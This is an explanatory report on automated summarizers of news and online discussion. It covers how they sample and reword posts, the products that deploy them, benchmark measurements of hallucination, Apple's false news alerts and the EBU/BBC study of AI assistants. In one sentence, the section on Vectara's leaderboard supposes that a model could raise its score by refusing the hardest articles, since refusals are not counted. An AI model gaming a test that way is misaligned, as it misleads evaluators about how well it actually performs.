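# Automated summaries of news and online discussion: what they leave out, what they change, and how to test and govern them

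## What are automated summarizers, and where do readers meet them?

An automated summarizer is software that condenses one or more texts into a shorter one. It may summarize a single news article, the comments under a video, or a week of posts about a trending topic. Most current summarizers use a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Companies have built summarizers into Facebook, YouTube, Reddit, the Chinese platform Weibo, iPhone notifications and search pages, so readers can see a summary of a discussion before the discussion itself, or instead of it.

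Shortening a text is a form of editing that involves choosing what to keep, how to phrase it and how much room to give each opinion. An editor makes those choices at a newspaper, while in an automated summarizer they result from code, a model's training and the settings a company picked, usually without a person looking at the text.

Summarizers can save readers a lot of time. A thread of a thousand comments, at thirty words each, runs to 30,000 words and takes about two hours to read, which is longer than most people have. YouTube's help page, *Explore comment topics*, says its summaries let viewers join a discussion "without having to read every comment". Social Media Today, though unimpressed by Facebook's summaries, agreed that reading every comment on a popular post is tedious. Without a summary, readers usually see only the first handful of comments, in an order the platform has chosen.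 According to Meta's *Facebook Feed Ranked Comments AI system*, updated in April 2026, Facebook checks which comments the reader may see, puts those of friends and the post's author first, scores the rest on signals such as relevance and popularity, and filters out comments that may break its rules. A summary that drew fairly on all thousand comments could well give a more accurate picture of the discussion than the top ten.

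### Copying and rewriting

Many forum users first met summarizers as bots, accounts run by a script, that replied to a link with a shortened version of the linked article. People who write long posts on the forum site Reddit often add a line marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") summarizing them. The Reddit bot autotldr took its name from this label and summarized news articles. By 2018 programmers knew it well enough that PyVideo's *SAMENVATTR, or, How to Make a Text Summarization Tool*, the listing for a conference talk, opens with the question of how it works.

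Such bots are extractive, meaning they copy sentences from the source rather than write their own. *Positivity Bias in AI-Generated Summaries of User-Generated Content* (2026) describes the usual method, which scores each piece of text by how much information it seems to carry and keeps the highest-scoring pieces. A very simple version ignores words like "the" and "of", counts how often every other word occurs in the article, and gives each sentence the average count of its words. It then prints the five or so highest-scoring sentences in their original order. In an article about a dam, sentences full of "dam" and "water" would score higher than the one sentence about a resident's ruined piano.

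PhantomInsights (2019) published a Reddit bot that summarized news in English or Spanish by ranking words and sentences with its own algorithm. RikudouSage (2023), in *Lemmy AutoTL;DR bot*, released the code of a similar bot for Lemmy, a Reddit-like network of independently run forums. The Lemmy bot extracts the article text from supported news sites, shortens it with an existing library called sumy, and posts the result as a reply. A bot like this can mislead by omitting information, or by dropping a sentence that qualified the one before it, but every sentence it posts comes from the source.

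An abstractive summary, by contrast, is newly worded. Training a neural network to write one requires many examples of long texts paired with short versions, and for years most of those examples came from news. In *TL;DR*, Völske, Potthast and colleagues (2017) found another source by searching a large crawl of Reddit for posts whose authors had added a TL;DR line. Each post provided both a text and its author's own summary.

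General-purpose LLMs later made special training unnecessary. AutoTLDR, a second Lemmy bot with a similar name, sent articles to OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo model with the instruction "Summarize this text in one paragraph. Include all important points." The instruction left the model to determine which points were important.

Rewording a source can introduce a kind of error that a bot that only copies text is very unlikely to make. A summary is faithful when its source supports everything it states. A hallucination is a statement that the source contradicts or does not support. Misattribution, a closely related error, is crediting a statement to a person, group or publisher that did not make it.

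### From thread to summary

A summarizer of online discussion usually collects posts, samples some of them, writes the summary and places it on the page. To see what each step can do, suppose a town plans to close its main street to cars, and a thousand people comment. Six hundred are in favour, three hundred are against, and a hundred are shopkeepers who want to know how deliveries will work.

Collecting the comments to be summarized already excludes some people, before any model runs. When YouTube (2023) announced its comment summaries, it said that they draw only on published comments, not on those that are held for review, contain blocked words or come from blocked users. If the town's video channel has blocked its angriest critics, the summary will leave out their comments. A creator can also remove a topic afterwards by deleting the comments that appear under it.

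Next, in the sampling stage, the system picks the posts or comments on which it will base the summary. On Weibo, it uses only a small part of the discussion, which readers may not realize. *Positivity Bias in AI-Generated Summaries of User-Generated Content* examined 2,421 hashtags from November 2024 that had machine-written summaries. Users had published 644,485 posts under these hashtags, and Weibo's system used 22,172 of them, or 3.4 percent, as reference posts. The average was about nine of 266 posts per hashtag. The real share was probably a little higher, because the total includes posts published up to three days after a hashtag last appeared on Weibo's trending list, and some of those must have come too late for the summary.

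A small sample can leave out a small group entirely. If a system drew ten comments at random from the street thread, it would miss every shopkeeper about one time in three. Real systems don't draw at random, and one that regularly selects popular or long comments has a salience bias, a systematic tendency to treat some kinds of content as more worth keeping. Researchers describe the outcome as coverage, the share of a source's content, or of one group's opinions, that reaches the summary.

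An audit of Reddit Answers, a search tool that replies to questions with summaries of Reddit discussions, shows how much this stage matters. For *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) asked it 10,000 questions three times each. The tool samples twice, first retrieving threads from across the site and then picking comments within them. A typical answer drew on about seven communities, each with its own norms and expertise, and they call this mixing "an editorial decision" about which parts of Reddit contribute to the answer. Retrieval largely determined the answer. For questions from large communities, two runs that retrieved the same threads produced nearly identical text in 89.6 percent of cases, but runs that retrieved different threads did so in only one of 8,657 pairs.

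At the writing stage, the system turns the selected material into the text of the summary. All of the rewording happens here, along with more omission, since even nine posts do not fit into three sentences. "Most residents welcome the plan, though some have concerns" and "Residents are divided over the plan" are both faithful to the street thread, but they leave different impressions because they differ in framing, the tone, wording and emphasis with which a text presents the same facts or opinions. Words such as "most" and "some" indicate how common each view is, often imprecisely. The Verge's *Meta ai facebook comments summaries*, a report from May 2024, quotes a Facebook summary about a bobcat sighting in Florida: "Some admired the sighting, with one commenter hoping the bobcat remembered sunscreen." One person's joke takes up more than half of that sentence, and a reader cannot tell whether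 "some" means four people or four hundred.

Some products mix extractive and abstractive summarization. Reddit Answers quotes selected comments word for word and surrounds them with abstractive prose in a narrator's voice.

Summaries also differ in where they appear. Facebook put its comment summaries at the top of the thread, where readers pass them on the way to the comments. On Weibo in December 2024, a user had to open the hashtag, scroll down to a folded box and click again to get the full summary on a new page. The same summary would reach very different numbers of people in those two positions, which matters for any claim about its influence.

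The four steps also explain why different kinds of evidence about summarizers cannot replace one another. In a laboratory test, researchers typically give a model a fixed text and grade what it writes, so the results are evidence about the writing stage and reveal little about sampling or placement. An audit of a deployed summarizer, one that people use in a real product, covers the whole process, though the auditors see it only from outside. Only experiments on people can measure what readers come to believe.

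### Why the editing is silent

Newspaper editors also select and trim the letters they publish, but readers know this and can complain to an editor named in the paper. A comment summary has no such editor. YouTube tells users that AI, not people, summarizes the topics and that accuracy may vary. This is a fair warning, but users who object to a summary have nobody to argue with, only a feedback form that trained staff review.

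Summaries also tend to appear without anyone asking for them, and the rules for when they appear can be unclear. In 2024 The Verge could not establish how Meta, Facebook's owner, chose which posts got one. Meta's published account of comment ranking describes the signals in fair detail but does not mention summaries, so outsiders cannot tell whether summaries use the same ranking.

Automated summaries also lack a record of what the system left out. Reddit Answers does better than most because it links each quotation to the original comment and lists the threads behind the answer with their scores and comment counts. Those links lead to what the system used, so a reader who wants to know what it left out has to open the threads and compare them with the summary, which is the work the summary was meant to save.

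All of this is technically avoidable. AutoTLDR listed under each summary the model it had used, the exact instruction, and whether it had cut the article off at 12,000 characters. If it had, it added a note that the summary might be inaccurate. The bot ran only when somebody mentioned it by name, and it skipped posts by anyone with the tag #nobot in their profile. It was a small service, limited to 100 summaries a day. But it did not record what the model left out of the text it received, and no product in the survey below is known to do so.

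### Products in use in late 2026

Facebook introduced comment summaries in 2024 and turned them on by default, according to JikGuard's *How to Turn Off Meta AI on Facebook* (2024). Lifewire's *turning off meta ai on facebook a step by step guide* gives the setting's label as "Allow comment summaries on your posts", which suggests that it controls only the summaries under a user's own posts and that the user would still see summaries under other people's. In December 2025, TechRadar's *How to turn off Meta AI Assistant* still explained how to remove the summaries, but Meta has not clearly confirmed that they were still running that year.

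Meta's newer tool, AI Mode, answers users' questions from public posts, Groups and short videos. It is a tab in Facebook search, announced on 15 June 2026. Jungco (2026), in *Meta’s New Facebook ‘AI Mode’ Pulls From Groups, Reels, and Posts*, cautioned that users who cannot easily see where an answer came from will struggle to judge it. The Next Web's *Facebook now has an AI search engine* reported that the rollout began in the United States, a month after Meta launched Forum, a separate app for Facebook Groups with a similar "Ask" tab.

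YouTube's comment topics feature was opt-in at first and is now on by default. It sorts the comments under a video into themes and summarizes each one. It began in November 2023 as an experiment on a small number of English-language videos, and paying subscribers could opt in. By August 2026, according to YouTube's help page, it was available on large comment sections in the mobile app, in every language that YouTube comments support. Viewers have to tap "Topics" to browse the themes, but according to the same page they cannot turn the feature off.

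Reddit Answers opened in December 2024 as a limited test in English in the United States, with links to the original threads, according to ContentGrip's *Reddit launches ‘Reddit Answers’*. It was running at full scale when Goyal and colleagues audited it in 2026. On 10 November 2026, Reddit added Reddit Reviews, which gathers comments about a product into a single page. Oberoi (2026), in *Reddit Reviews want to turn user discussions into easily digestible product reviews*, reports that it covers about 10,000 products and is available only to American users, with an expansion planned for 2027. Each page has a summary, links to the original conversations and a label that marks opinion as positive, mixed or negative. The label is an extreme form of weighing opinions, since it reduces hundreds of comments to one word. Reddit says that businesses cannot pay to have a product featured, but Hutchinson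 (2026), in *Reddit tests AI-compiled product reviews*, notes that brands and retailers supply some of the images, prices and purchase links. Google Maps and Amazon also summarize customer reviews.

Weibo introduced its hashtag summaries in 2024, and that November about a fifth of the hashtags on its trending list had one. *From Individuals to Crowds* (2025) used a related Weibo tool, AI Search, to find hashtags for a dataset of public reactions. On X, formerly Twitter, the company's Grok model has used users' posts to write summaries of trending stories. Around the start of 2025, these appeared in the "For You" tab of the Explore page for paying subscribers, according to The Keyword's *Meta's AI comment summaries*, but the feature may have changed since.

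Phones show summaries in notifications, so people can read them without opening an app. Apple's optional summaries condense long or stacked notifications, such as those from a busy group chat. Apple suspended summaries for news apps after false news alerts, then restored them in 2025 with iOS 26, its iPhone software. Summarized text now appears in italics, and 9to5Mac reported that news summaries also carry the line "Summarized by Apple Intelligence". Users who enable news summaries see a red warning that summarization "may change the meaning of the original headlines", according to Ars Technica, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *Apple Intelligence News Summaries Are Back in the Fourth Beta Builds*.

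Reports differ on whether news summaries are on by default. In *iOS 26 beta 4 revives AI-summarized news notifications on your iPhone*, iDownloadBlog expected them to come on automatically, while 9to5Mac described a setup screen that asks first. TechRadar's *I’ve disabled this iOS 26 Apple Intelligence feature* likewise describes tick boxes for three groups of apps (news and entertainment, communication and social, and all others), and switches for individual apps. On balance, iPhone owners seem to get a real choice, and more control than YouTube viewers have.

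Search engines show summaries to the largest and least specialized audience. Google has shown its AI Overviews above the ordinary links since 2024, though people searching may have expected a list of pages. Search summaries and forum summaries can rest on very different sources, even for the same question. Goyal and colleagues put 1,000 of their advice questions to two OpenAI models with web search available. Of the 4,932 citations the models returned, 18 were to Reddit, and far more were to official and medical sites such as those of the US tax authority and the Mayo Clinic.

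## How often do summaries say things their sources do not?

Models now rarely add or change anything when they summarize short news articles. In one automatic test, the best models of August 2025 did so in about one summary in a hundred. On longer and more technical articles, several leading models of late 2025 did so in more than one summary in ten. Researchers who checked summaries of conversations by hand found at least one error in most of them. These tests differ in what they count as an error and in whether people or software do the checking, so the rates are hard to interpret without knowing how they were measured.

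All of these figures come from laboratory tests. Journalists at the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union found far more errors in AI assistants' answers about the news, but those assistants also had to find their own sources.

### What counts as an error

A summary can be unfaithful to its source in two ways. Suppose an article gives May as the month a bridge will close. If the summary gives March, it contradicts the source, which researchers call an intrinsic error. If the summary adds that the bridge is the oldest in the county, and the article doesn't mention its age, the error is extrinsic, because the source neither supports nor contradicts the statement.

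An extrinsic statement may be true, because faithfulness means agreement with the source, not with the facts. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a passage that says water has a smell. A summary of it that calls water odorless is a hallucination, although it is correct. This rule suits online discussion, where many comments are wrong, because a summarizer that quietly corrected them would misrepresent what people had written.

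Readers welcome some additions, such as the country a little-known city is in. FaithBench, a collection of summaries labeled by people, therefore has three classes of error. A benign hallucination goes beyond the source but is supported by common knowledge or logic. An unwanted one either contradicts the source or adds something that is neither in the source nor true. The third class, questionable, is for cases on which reasonable people disagree.

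Counting different kinds of error can change which model looks best. Bao and colleagues had ten models summarize the same 66 passages and labelled each summary by its worst error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, had an unwanted hallucination in 49 percent of its summaries, the fourth-lowest rate of the ten. When questionable and benign hallucinations were also counted, its rate rose to 84 percent and it fell to joint seventh. It often added true information that was not in the passage, which some readers may want and others may not. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use because the models date from 2024 and the researchers deliberately picked passages on which automatic detectors disagreed.

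### Checking a summary claim by claim

The most careful way to measure faithfulness starts by splitting the summary into claims, each small enough to be right or wrong on its own. "The mayor, who took office in May, vetoed the budget" contains two claims. The checker then looks in the source for a passage that supports or contradicts each claim, labels the claim, and counts the labels.

Two common measures of accuracy give very different numbers. One is the share of claims that the source supports. The other, which most leaderboards use, is the share of summaries with at least one unsupported claim, and it rises with length even if the error rate per claim stays the same. If each claim has an independent chance *p* of being unsupported, a summary of *n* claims contains an error with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With a 1 percent chance per claim, that is about 4 percent for four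 claims and 18 percent for twenty.

Checking summaries by hand is slow and expensive, so most large tests use software. One kind is a trained detector, a fairly small model built only for this task. The best known is the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) from Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, Vectara started from a Microsoft language model, trained it to recognize whether one text follows from another, and then trained it further on summaries. HHEM scores a summary against its source from 0 to 1, and Vectara counts any score below 0.5 as a hallucination.

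The other kind is an LLM judge, a general-purpose language model instructed to grade another model's output. It needs no special training and can give reasons for its verdict, though those reasons may be no more reliable than the verdict.

Splitting a summary into claims does not always help these checkers. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) compared checking whole summaries with checking single claims on four collections of summaries with human labels. On FaithBench, an open version of HHEM did little better than chance with whole summaries and clearly better with single claims. OpenAI's GPT-4o did somewhat better with whole summaries, but the instructions also differed, so splitting may not explain the whole difference. GPT-4o probably did worse with single claims because a claim can lose its context when it is cut out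 of a paragraph. Another model split the summaries, and any mistakes it made would also affect the scores.

### How far the checkers agree with people

Researchers usually score a checker by its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unfaithful summaries it catches and the share of faithful ones it passes. Random guessing scores 50 percent. Bao and colleagues tested twelve detectors and judges on FaithBench, and the best reached 58 percent. The scores were low partly because they had chosen summaries that were hard for some of these same detectors. Tamber and colleagues used four collections, and GPT-4o had the best average across them, at 77 percent. With the same instructions, it reached 85 percent on one set of news summaries and about 63 percent on FaithBench.

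FaithJudge, the method Tamber and colleagues propose, narrows this gap by giving the judge worked examples. Each FaithBench article has summaries from ten models. When the judge grades one summary, it also receives the other nine, with the passages that human annotators marked, their labels and the relevant parts of the article. These examples show which mistakes models tend to make with that article and how people assessed them.

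With the examples, OpenAI's o3-mini judged clear cases with a balanced accuracy of 84 percent, up from 69 percent for the best result without them. It flagged 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations and passed 176 of the 203 faithful ones. It did much worse in the gray area, where it flagged 34 of 84 benign cases and 38 of 67 questionable ones. In a separate comparison that counted all gray cases as errors, balanced accuracy was 77.6 percent.

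The method requires someone to first annotate several summaries of the same article. This is reasonable for a leaderboard that reuses its articles for years, but it doesn't work for a discussion thread that is only hours old.

All these scores are measured against labels from human annotators, who don't fully agree either. Bao and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. It was 0.75 for summaries that were either faithful or had an unwanted hallucination, and 0.58 when questionable cases formed a separate class. The annotators, most of them specialists in the subject, had discussed their differences before these figures were calculated. In the first round, when they worked alone, agreement was sometimes as low as zero. An automatic judge can't be much more reliable than the labels it has to match,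 so part of the missing 16 percent probably comes from inconsistency in the human labels.

An imperfect checker is especially misleading when errors are rare. Suppose a judge with FaithJudge's accuracy grades 1,000 summaries, of which 50 are unfaithful. It catches about 41 of those but also wrongly flags about 126 of the 950 faithful ones. The measured error rate is then 17 percent, when the true rate is 5 percent. False alarms should be less common on summaries that are easier to judge than FaithBench's, but even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than there are real errors.

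The measured hallucination rate also depends on which model is the judge. Tamber and colleagues had three models grade the same 511 responses by o3-mini, which included summaries, answers to questions and short business descriptions. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged hallucinations in 6 percent of them, o3-mini itself in 13 percent and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in 18 percent. When the judges graded all three models, each ranked Llama 4 Maverick last, including Llama 4 Maverick itself, and they nearly agreed on the other two. An LLM judge's ranking of models may therefore be more trustworthy than the hallucination rates it reports.

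### Low rates on short articles, higher rates on hard ones

Vectara has run a public leaderboard, the *Hallucination Leaderboard*, since 2023. The original test used about 1,000 articles from sources such as the BBC, CNN, the Daily Mail and Wikipedia. They were short, with a median of roughly 217 words, and a quarter had 42 or fewer. Each model summarized every article, and HHEM graded the summaries. As of 12 August 2025, the top models had error rates between 0.6 and 1.1 percent.

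HHEM flagged so few summaries there that it cannot have raised many false alarms. It is harder to know how many errors it missed. In the comparison by Tamber and colleagues, the open version of HHEM averaged 66 percent balanced accuracy when it graded whole summaries, so a true rate of 2 or 3 percent would not be very surprising, though that would still be low.

By late 2025 the leading models had similar scores, and Vectara replaced the articles. The new set has more than 7,700, on subjects including law, medicine, finance and technology. About half are complex, such as pages from the technical manual of an electronic device, and the longest are 32,000 tokens, or very roughly 24,000 words. Vectara instructs the models to use only the passage, infer nothing, and keep the summary to at most 20 percent of the original length.

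Error rates rose sharply. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 had rates above 10 percent, and Google's newly released Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, had the lowest rate, at 3.3 percent. Vectara leaves refusals out of the error rate, so a model could improve its score by refusing to summarize the hardest articles, but the published ranking included only models that answered at least 95 percent of the time.

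Vectara changed several things at once, so its results don't show that harder articles alone make models ten times less faithful. The new leaderboard uses different instructions and the company's commercial version of HHEM, whereas the original used an open version, according to Tamber and colleagues. Longer articles also allow longer summaries, which contain more claims that could be wrong, and a detector may make more mistakes on long technical texts. Because Vectara's articles are private, developers can't train on them, but outsiders can't check its verdicts either.

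A model's hallucination rate clearly depends on which articles it summarizes. Within the new set, Vectara found higher rates for complex articles than for simple ones, and generally higher rates for longer articles than for shorter ones. FaithJudge offers a cleaner comparison, because the judge and the method stay the same while the articles change. It found hallucinations in 29 of GPT-4o's 72 summaries of FaithBench articles (40 percent), but in only 15 of 150 summaries from another collection, RAGTruth (10 percent).

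The figures therefore apply to some deployed summarizers better than to others. A notification that condenses one news alert is closest to the short articles. For a thread of a thousand comments, the input is around 30,000 words, longer than any text in Vectara's harder set, unless the product samples a few comments first.

These scores are from late 2025 and don't cover the newer models behind products in late 2026. Stronger models may not have solved the problem. On the harder set, Gemini 3 Pro was the newest and among the most capable models, but its error rate was four times that of Flash-Lite. A model that reasons at length may be more likely to add conclusions the article doesn't state, which Vectara's instructions forbid, but that is a guess. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) also lists Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly ahead of the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, with error rates of 6.3 and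 6.7 percent across several tasks. The other ten models listed had rates between 10 and 21 percent.

### What changes when the source is a conversation

An article generally has one narrator, while a conversation has several people who interrupt, answer and correct one another. To summarize a conversation, a model must turn "I" and "you" into names, keep track of who replied to what, and separate what somebody proposed from what the group agreed. It can fail at any of these steps even if it reports every individual fact correctly.

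In *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) sort the possible errors into ten classes. Five concern the whole conversation, and five concern the content of a single turn (one speaker's contribution). They also tested how well LLM judges could detect errors in most of these classes. The table gives two judges' balanced accuracy at the level of the whole summary, where 50 percent is chance.

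| Error class | What goes wrong | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong turn sequence | Events appear in the wrong order | 78% | 73% |
| Missed turn | A whole contribution disappears | 83% | 60% |
| Speaker misattribution | The wrong person gets the credit | 71% | 73% |
| Speaker identity bias | The summary assumes a speaker's gender, race or the like | not tested | not tested |
| Viewpoint distortion | Something a speaker said becomes a fact | 78% | 57% |
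| Wrong linking | Real details end up attached to the wrong things | 69% | 54% |
| Changed meaning | New wording alters the sense | 55% | 52% |
| Extrinsic conversation | A speaker gets words that nobody said | 63% | 65% |
| Extrinsic context | The summary adds its own explanation | 73% | 73% |
| Missed conversation | Any detail at all is missing | not tested | not tested |

Viewpoint distortion is easy to overlook. In one example, an assistant tells a user that it is looking up a steak recipe, and the summary reports as fact that it began looking one up, though the conversation doesn't show whether it did. Ramnath and colleagues regard this as harmless in casual chat but serious in, for example, a bank's record of a customer call.

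In one study, professional annotators checked summaries that Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had written of 192 conversations between a person and an AI assistant. Seventy percent of the summaries contained at least one hallucination. Sixty-two percent had errors within a turn, and 24 percent had hallucinations about the order or the speakers. Twenty-one percent distorted a viewpoint, and 30 percent left out at least one entire turn, most often from the middle of the conversation. Added explanations and invented remarks tended to come at the end of the summary, because the model often closed with a comment of its own.

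The 70 percent figure is not comparable with Vectara's 10 percent. The annotators checked for each kind of error separately, using strict definitions. They counted an added explanation as a hallucination even when it was correct, whereas FaithBench would class many of these as benign. The summarizer was also an older and smaller model than the leading ones of late 2025. Strictness therefore probably explains much of the difference, but the errors of order and speaker are real, and a test on news articles would seldom reveal them.

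An LLM judge would not reliably catch these errors. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 67 and 68 percent when given the list of error classes and asked whether a summary contained any hallucination. Both were close to guessing on changed meaning, the class that includes a question turned into a statement or a suggestion reported as a decision. Ramnath and colleagues think the judges may accept more rewording than the study's annotators did. Even so, a company that screened its summaries with such a judge would miss many of these errors.

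Public threads differ from these conversations in ways that probably matter. The conversations had two alternating speakers, named "Human" and "Assistant", and ran for 4 to 20 turns. Those names give a summarizer little reason to guess anyone's gender, and the annotators found no case of speaker identity bias. A thread under a news story may have hundreds of speakers, replies to comments far up the page, and jokes that depend on both. Some products credit views to "some users" instead of naming anyone, which avoids naming the wrong person but makes the summary harder to check.

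### Six comments, checked claim by claim

Suppose the plan to close the main street to cars had drawn only six comments. Ruth is in favor because her children walk to school that way. Tom, who runs the bakery, asks how his flour will be delivered. Joan replies that the council could let trucks in before 10 a.m. Pete replies to Joan, "Brilliant. Nobody in this town has ever needed to park." Nadia writes that the next town closed its main street and the shops lost a third of their trade. Colin would like to try the closure on weekends first.

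A summarizer then produces this: "Most commenters support the closure, and Pete called it brilliant. Tom said the council will let trucks in before ten. When the next town closed its street, shops lost a third of their trade. Colin proposed a weekend trial to cut pollution."

It reads well, and a person who hadn't seen the thread would have no reason to doubt it. Split into claims, it fares badly.

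| Claim | What is in the thread | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Most commenters support the closure | Ruth does; even with Joan and Colin, that makes three of six | Contradicted |
| Pete called it brilliant | He used the word sarcastically, to object | Contradicted: changed meaning |
| Tom made the point about trucks | Joan made it, in reply to Tom's question | Contradicted: speaker misattribution |
| The council will let trucks in before ten | Joan suggested that it could | Unsupported: changed meaning |
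| Shops in the next town lost a third of their trade | Nadia wrote this and gave no evidence | Debatable: viewpoint distortion |
| Colin proposed a weekend trial | He did | Supported |
| Colin wants to cut pollution | He gave no reason | Unsupported: extrinsic context |

The source clearly supports one of the seven claims, or two if the checker accepts Nadia's figure as a fair report of the thread. On a leaderboard that counts summaries, this one would be a failure, the same as a summary whose only error was Colin's invented motive. But the errors differ greatly in their effects. The summary publicly presents Pete as a supporter of a plan he dislikes, and Tom may stop worrying about his flour because of a rule that doesn't exist.

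Pete's comment is also the hardest for software to check. He used the word "brilliant" in a reply about the plan, so a checker that looks for matching words would approve the claim. Only the next sentence shows that he was joking, and recognizing the joke requires knowing that people in towns need to park.

Checking a summary's claims against the source also cannot reveal what the summary omits. This summary leaves out Tom's question about deliveries, the main practical problem anyone raised, but the omission doesn't make any of its claims false. If an editor deleted every claim except the one the thread clearly supports, "Colin proposed a weekend trial," the summary would get a perfect score for faithfulness, but readers would learn almost nothing about the discussion.

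## What happened when summarizers handled the news in public?

Summarizers in public use have shown people false news, sometimes under the name of a news organization that had not reported it. Apple's is the best-known case because the company withdrew its summaries of news alerts in January 2025 after a series of errors.

The largest study covers a related product, AI assistants that answer questions about the news. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, found a significant problem in 45 percent of the answers they graded. Most of those answers had sourcing problems, and about a fifth of all answers had serious errors of fact or quotation.

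### Apple's false alerts

An iPhone with Apple's summaries switched on merges several alerts from one app into a single notification, with a few words for each story. On 21 November 2024, a notification under the New York Times's name began "Netanyahu arrested". The newspaper had reported only that the International Criminal Court had issued an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister. A journalist at ProPublica, an American investigative news site, drew attention to the mistake, though the BBC could not independently verify a screenshot of the notification.

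Apple brought the feature to Britain in December, and within days it produced a worse error. It displayed "Luigi Mangione shoots himself" under the BBC's name, followed by accurate summaries of stories from Syria and South Korea. Mangione, accused of murdering the head of an American health insurer, had not shot himself. The BBC complained to Apple, which declined to comment. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, argued in a statement printed by 9to5Mac that generative AI was too immature to produce reliable information for the public.

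Two more false alerts appeared on 3 January 2025, according to MacRumors' *BBC Calls Out Apple's AI Feature for Creating More Fake News Headlines*. One called Luke Littler the world darts champion before he had played the final. The other said the tennis star Rafael Nadal had come out as gay, but the original story was about a Brazilian player.

Apple then gave its first response, promising an update that would show more clearly when a text was a summary, as MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Update Will Add Clarification to Prevent Fake Headline Confusion* (2025) reported. Critics thought this inadequate because a label leaves the false headline in place. In mid-January, after a Washington Post columnist reported an error in a summary of his own paper's news, Apple switched the summaries off for news and entertainment apps, starting with test versions of its next software update.

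Reporters Without Borders wanted the feature to stay off until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline. No company could have met that condition with software alone. Jonathan Bright of the Alan Turing Institute, quoted in the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, said firms had no systematic way to rule out hallucinations other than human oversight.

According to AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26*, Apple restored news summaries six months later in a test version of iOS 26. It released them to everyone that September with a warning and a label, although the BBC had asked it not to bring them back. heise's *AI summaries reactivated* gives an example from the test period, in which five news items became a nonsensical but harmless notification that began "Cannabis smells everywhere" and ended "smell and age intelligence".

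There is little evidence since then, and it is mostly favorable. About a month after the release, 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* found no public reports of errors. Its writer had noticed about one inaccurate summary a week in iOS 18, across all his apps, and could not recall any in iOS 26. Apple has revealed little about what it changed. AI Forensics, a nonprofit, later audited Apple's summaries for bias, which is a separate question from how often they get the news wrong. Christoffel (2026), in *Apple Intelligence has 20+ brand new features in iOS 27*, reports that many of the new features run on a newer generation of Apple's AI, so experience with iOS 26 may be a poor guide to current phones.

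### Why a few words go wrong so easily

The shortness of a news alert makes it harder to summarize in some ways. An alert states its main fact once, while an article usually repeats it in the headline, the first paragraph and a quotation or two, so a model that misreads one sentence can still get the fact from another. Apple's software shortens the alert without seeing the article, and heise doubts that this will change soon, because fetching the article would be hard to reconcile with Apple's focus on privacy.

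Editors have also already cut an alert to its essential words, so removing one more can reverse its meaning. "Netanyahu arrested" is roughly what remains of a report about an arrest warrant when the summary drops the word "warrant". Pixel Envy's *BBC Complains to Apple Over Misleading Shooting Headline* describes a summary about a "vaccine lawyer" helping to choose health officials, when the man was an anti-vaccine lawyer. An omission from a two-word summary can leave the reader believing something false, whereas an omission from a summary of a few paragraphs usually just leaves them less informed.

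Stacking unrelated stories adds to the risk because the model receives them all at once and can attach a detail from one to a person in another. Even if it never mixes them up, each extra story is another chance for an error.

The model is probably small. Willison (2024), in *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*, understood that the summaries came from Apple's own model, which runs on the phone and has 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Running the model on the phone keeps private messages off Apple's servers, but the model has to be small to fit. Vectara measured error rates of around 1 percent on short articles for the best models it tested, so those rates can't be used to estimate how often a model like this one makes errors.

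Finally, the phone displayed these summaries under the publisher's name and logo, with only a small icon to mark them as Apple's work. Every false alert therefore also attributed a false claim to the publisher. A reader who believed the alert had no particular reason to open the app and see the correct headline.

### What the EBU and BBC tested

The BBC first tested AI assistants on the news in December 2024 and published the results in February 2025. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) was a much larger follow-up. In it, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries questioned the free versions of Perplexity, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini in 14 languages.

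The broadcasters chose 30 questions from real searches, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" and "Who is the Pope?" Some added questions about local news. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Many broadcasters normally block AI companies from their websites but lifted those blocks for the test. The broadcasters collected the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025.

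In all, 271 journalists graded 3,062 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them. They looked for five kinds of problem:

- **Accuracy:** wrong facts, or quotations that do not match the source.
- **Sourcing:** claims that the cited source does not support, or no links to sources at all.
- **Opinion as fact:** somebody's view presented as established.
- **Editorializing:** judgments that the assistant added but a reader might credit to the broadcaster.
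- **Context:** missing information that a non-expert would need.

For each kind, the journalists recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues. A factual error was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. A team at each broadcaster then checked that every significant issue had clear evidence. Checking a single answer could take several hours, which few ordinary users would spend.

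The main results cover the 2,709 answers to the shared questions. Of these, 45 percent had at least one significant issue, and 81 percent had an issue of any size. Thirty-one percent had significant sourcing problems, 20 percent had significant accuracy problems, and 14 percent lacked important context. The table shows the share of each assistant's answers that had significant issues. Its facts column excludes misquotations, and its last two columns come from the EBU's published counts.

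| Assistant | Any issue | Sourcing | Facts | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |

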